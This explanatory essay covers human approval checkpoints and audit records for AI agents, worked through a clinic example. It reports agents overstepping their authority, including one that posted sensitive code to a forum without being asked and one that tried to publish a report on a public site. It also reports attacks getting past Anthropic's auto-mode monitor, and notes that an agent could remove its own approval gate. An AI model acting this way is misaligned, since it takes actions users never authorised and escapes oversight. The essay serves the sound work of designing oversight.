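Approving the same thing repeatedly wastes a reviewer's time, so the design lets software reuse an earlier decision when the circumstances match exactly. The software records each reuse as a new entry linked to the original decision. This is stricter than a permission that lasts for a whole session, because any relevant difference sends the request back to a person.

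Bindschaedler and colleagues tested reuse on 271,035 past decisions about computer code, translations and writing suggestions. The results varied widely:

| Type of decision | Reviews avoided by reuse | Avoided reviews where the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by agents | 0.9% | About 4% |
| Translations | 16.8% | About 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | About 38% |

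The last column divides the overall rate of disagreement by the share of reviews avoided. A disagreement shows that an earlier approval can be a poor substitute for a new one, even when the software treats two cases as the same. It is not necessarily a mistake, since two people can reasonably prefer different wording.

An automatic rule for short, low-risk translations did worse. It skipped another 8.2% of reviews, and in about 63% of those cases its decision differed from the human one. The ledger made it possible to trace the additional disagreements to that rule. A clinic would need to be able to do the same if it let software approve some of its emails.

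The experiments reconstructed records from old data, and nobody has yet compared the design with an approval system in real use. None of the data included proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers had to invent it. The guarantee also fails if someone takes control of the adapter or the ledger.

More importantly, the design cannot check whether an approval is correct. If the clerk approved the email without seeing the original invoice, the adapter would confirm that she had approved that exact email and then send Patient B's diagnosis to the wrong insurer.

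### What the record needs

The clinic may need the record months later, when the clerk has forgotten the email. The table lists what the record should contain. Bindschaedler and colleagues include most of these items in their design.

| Item | Example at the clinic | What it can establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The final email, attachments and recipient | Whether the agent sent what the clerk approved |
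| Evidence | The invoice and patient record as the clerk saw them | Whether she could have noticed the mismatch |
| Authority | The manager's instruction and the current rule on disclosures | Whether anyone had allowed this kind of action |
| Reviewer | The clerk's name, role and right to approve disclosures | Who has to explain the decision |
| Decision | Her answer, any edits and her reason | What she accepted and why |
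| Times | When she received the request and when she answered | Whether she had time to read it |
| Result | Confirmation from the email system | Whether the action took place |

The result needs its own entry because an approved action can still fail. For example, an email system may reject the message, or the adapter may have to retry.

Each checkpoint should also separately record what the user authorised the agent to do, because the agent's permissions show only what it is able to do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested this difference on 286 tasks. In one, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent found the right answer, but without being asked, it also posted a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. A log of the post would not show that the user had authorised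 the agent only to read the forum.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The tasks put them under pressure and deliberately left the unauthorised action possible, so this rate does not represent everyday use. The rate was 14.0% when agents consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they did not. Asking may have helped, because the simulated user refused unauthorised proposals, but agents may also have asked more often in tasks where they were less likely to overstep. The three rates imply that agents consulted the user in only about a third of runs, which is a good reason to have software enforce the checkpoint instead of relying on the agent to ask.

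The record, like a detailed log, holds another copy of the diagnosis. The clinic could keep the evidence in its patient records system, where access is already restricted, and put only the hash in the ledger. Anyone who later opened the evidence could confirm that it was unchanged. But a hash cannot restore a deleted document, so the clinic would have to keep the evidence for as long as it might need to explain the decision.

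The record can also help the clinic find out whether its checkpoint works. The review formula depends on the share of faults that reviewers catch, which approvals alone do not reveal. The clinic could occasionally insert test requests with a mismatched date of birth, block the adapter from sending them, and count how many the clerks reject. If clerks catch only one in seven, the checkpoint needs a better screen, fewer requests or a different reviewer.

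### How much autonomy should an agent have?

Mitchell and colleagues would rule out the most autonomous agents. They argue that risks to people rise as users give up more control, and that an agent free to create and run any code could override human control. They accept that more autonomous agents can be more helpful, but prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control.

This view deserves serious consideration because an approval gate is software, and an agent that can rewrite the software or find the password can remove the gate. But the ban would not cover the clinic's agent, which chooses among tools people have given it and does not write new ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that errors can cascade in such agents. Their position therefore limits how autonomous an agent may be but does not settle where to put checkpoints in agents within that limit.

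Anthropic, by contrast, warns governments against requiring a person to approve every action. It argues in its study that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that people should instead be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. Anthropic found that people already supervise complex work less closely, with a person involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

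These figures show that people can intervene less without getting worse results, at least in programming, but not that monitoring prevents irreversible harm. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, while Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take far more effort. A clerk watching the clinic's agent would have seen nothing wrong before it sent the diagnosis. Anthropic also sells agents, so it benefits commercially if governments don't require frequent approvals.

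Approving a plan is a compromise between approving every action and monitoring. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews, edits and approves the agent's whole plan before it starts. Anthropic finds that users usually most want to exercise judgement at this stage. At the clinic, a reviewer could catch a plan to contact insurers about invoices that patients had already paid. But a plan to "match each invoice to a patient and send the diagnosis to the insurer" is reasonable, and the reviewer could not tell from it that the agent was about to confuse two patients.

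Software can also check every action and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Auto mode works roughly like this. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

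With this approach, a person never sees the mistakes that the software classifies as safe. When the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with attacks designed to get past it, the system missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. A general check for risky actions might also miss a mistake in an ordinary email to a known insurer. The clinic would need a check designed for its own work, such as comparing dates of birth, or an auditor like the one in AgentPrivArena with access to the original invoice. It should also have a clerk review a random sample of the emails that the software passed, to estimate how many mistakes the software misses.

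Singapore's framework for agentic AI combines several of these ideas. Minister Josephine Teo announced it at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It covers four areas, which the country's digital ministry lists in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*:

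- limiting the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data;
- making people accountable by defining "significant checkpoints" that require human approval;
- testing the agent and applying technical controls throughout its use;
- giving users the information and training they need to act responsibly.

The word "significant" means that the framework does not ask people to approve everything. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* explains that it also recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring to counter automation bias, and a clear division of responsibility within the organisation and in its contracts. An update on 20 May added case studies and further practices for multi-agent systems and third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

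This combination suits the clinic better than any one of the other approaches. Access limits would keep the agent away from records it did not need, a gate would protect the diagnoses, and audits would show whether the gate worked. But the clinic would still have to decide which checkpoints were significant, and that depends on the costs.

### Cost and delay

If the clinic's agent sends one diagnosis in each of its 200 daily tasks and a proper check takes two minutes, a clerk would need 6 hours 40 minutes to review them all, almost a full working day. If software first compared the dates of birth and patient numbers and sent her only the 2% of cases with a mismatch or a missing detail, she would have four cases a day and could spend ten minutes on each. She would probably also catch a larger share of the mistakes, because she would have more time per case and more reason to expect a mistake.

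Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that, with auto mode's automated checks, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users also submitted about 25% more code changes. The second figure may overstate the benefit, because more productive programmers may have been more likely to turn auto mode on, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more useful software.

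A gate delays the action behind it, but the agent can continue with other work. As Pearson and colleagues explain, LangGraph can save the state of a paused task and resume it after a reviewer responds, even if the program has restarted in the meantime. The clinic's agent could prepare emails overnight, leave them for the clerk and move on to the next invoice, since an insurer can usually wait until morning for a diagnosis.

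Some irreversible actions cannot wait for human approval. If a hospital agent finds at 3 am that a patient is about to receive two drugs that are dangerous together, it should warn the nurse at once, even though the warning might be wrong and cannot be unsent. The hospital should let the agent send that warning and notify a doctor at the same time.
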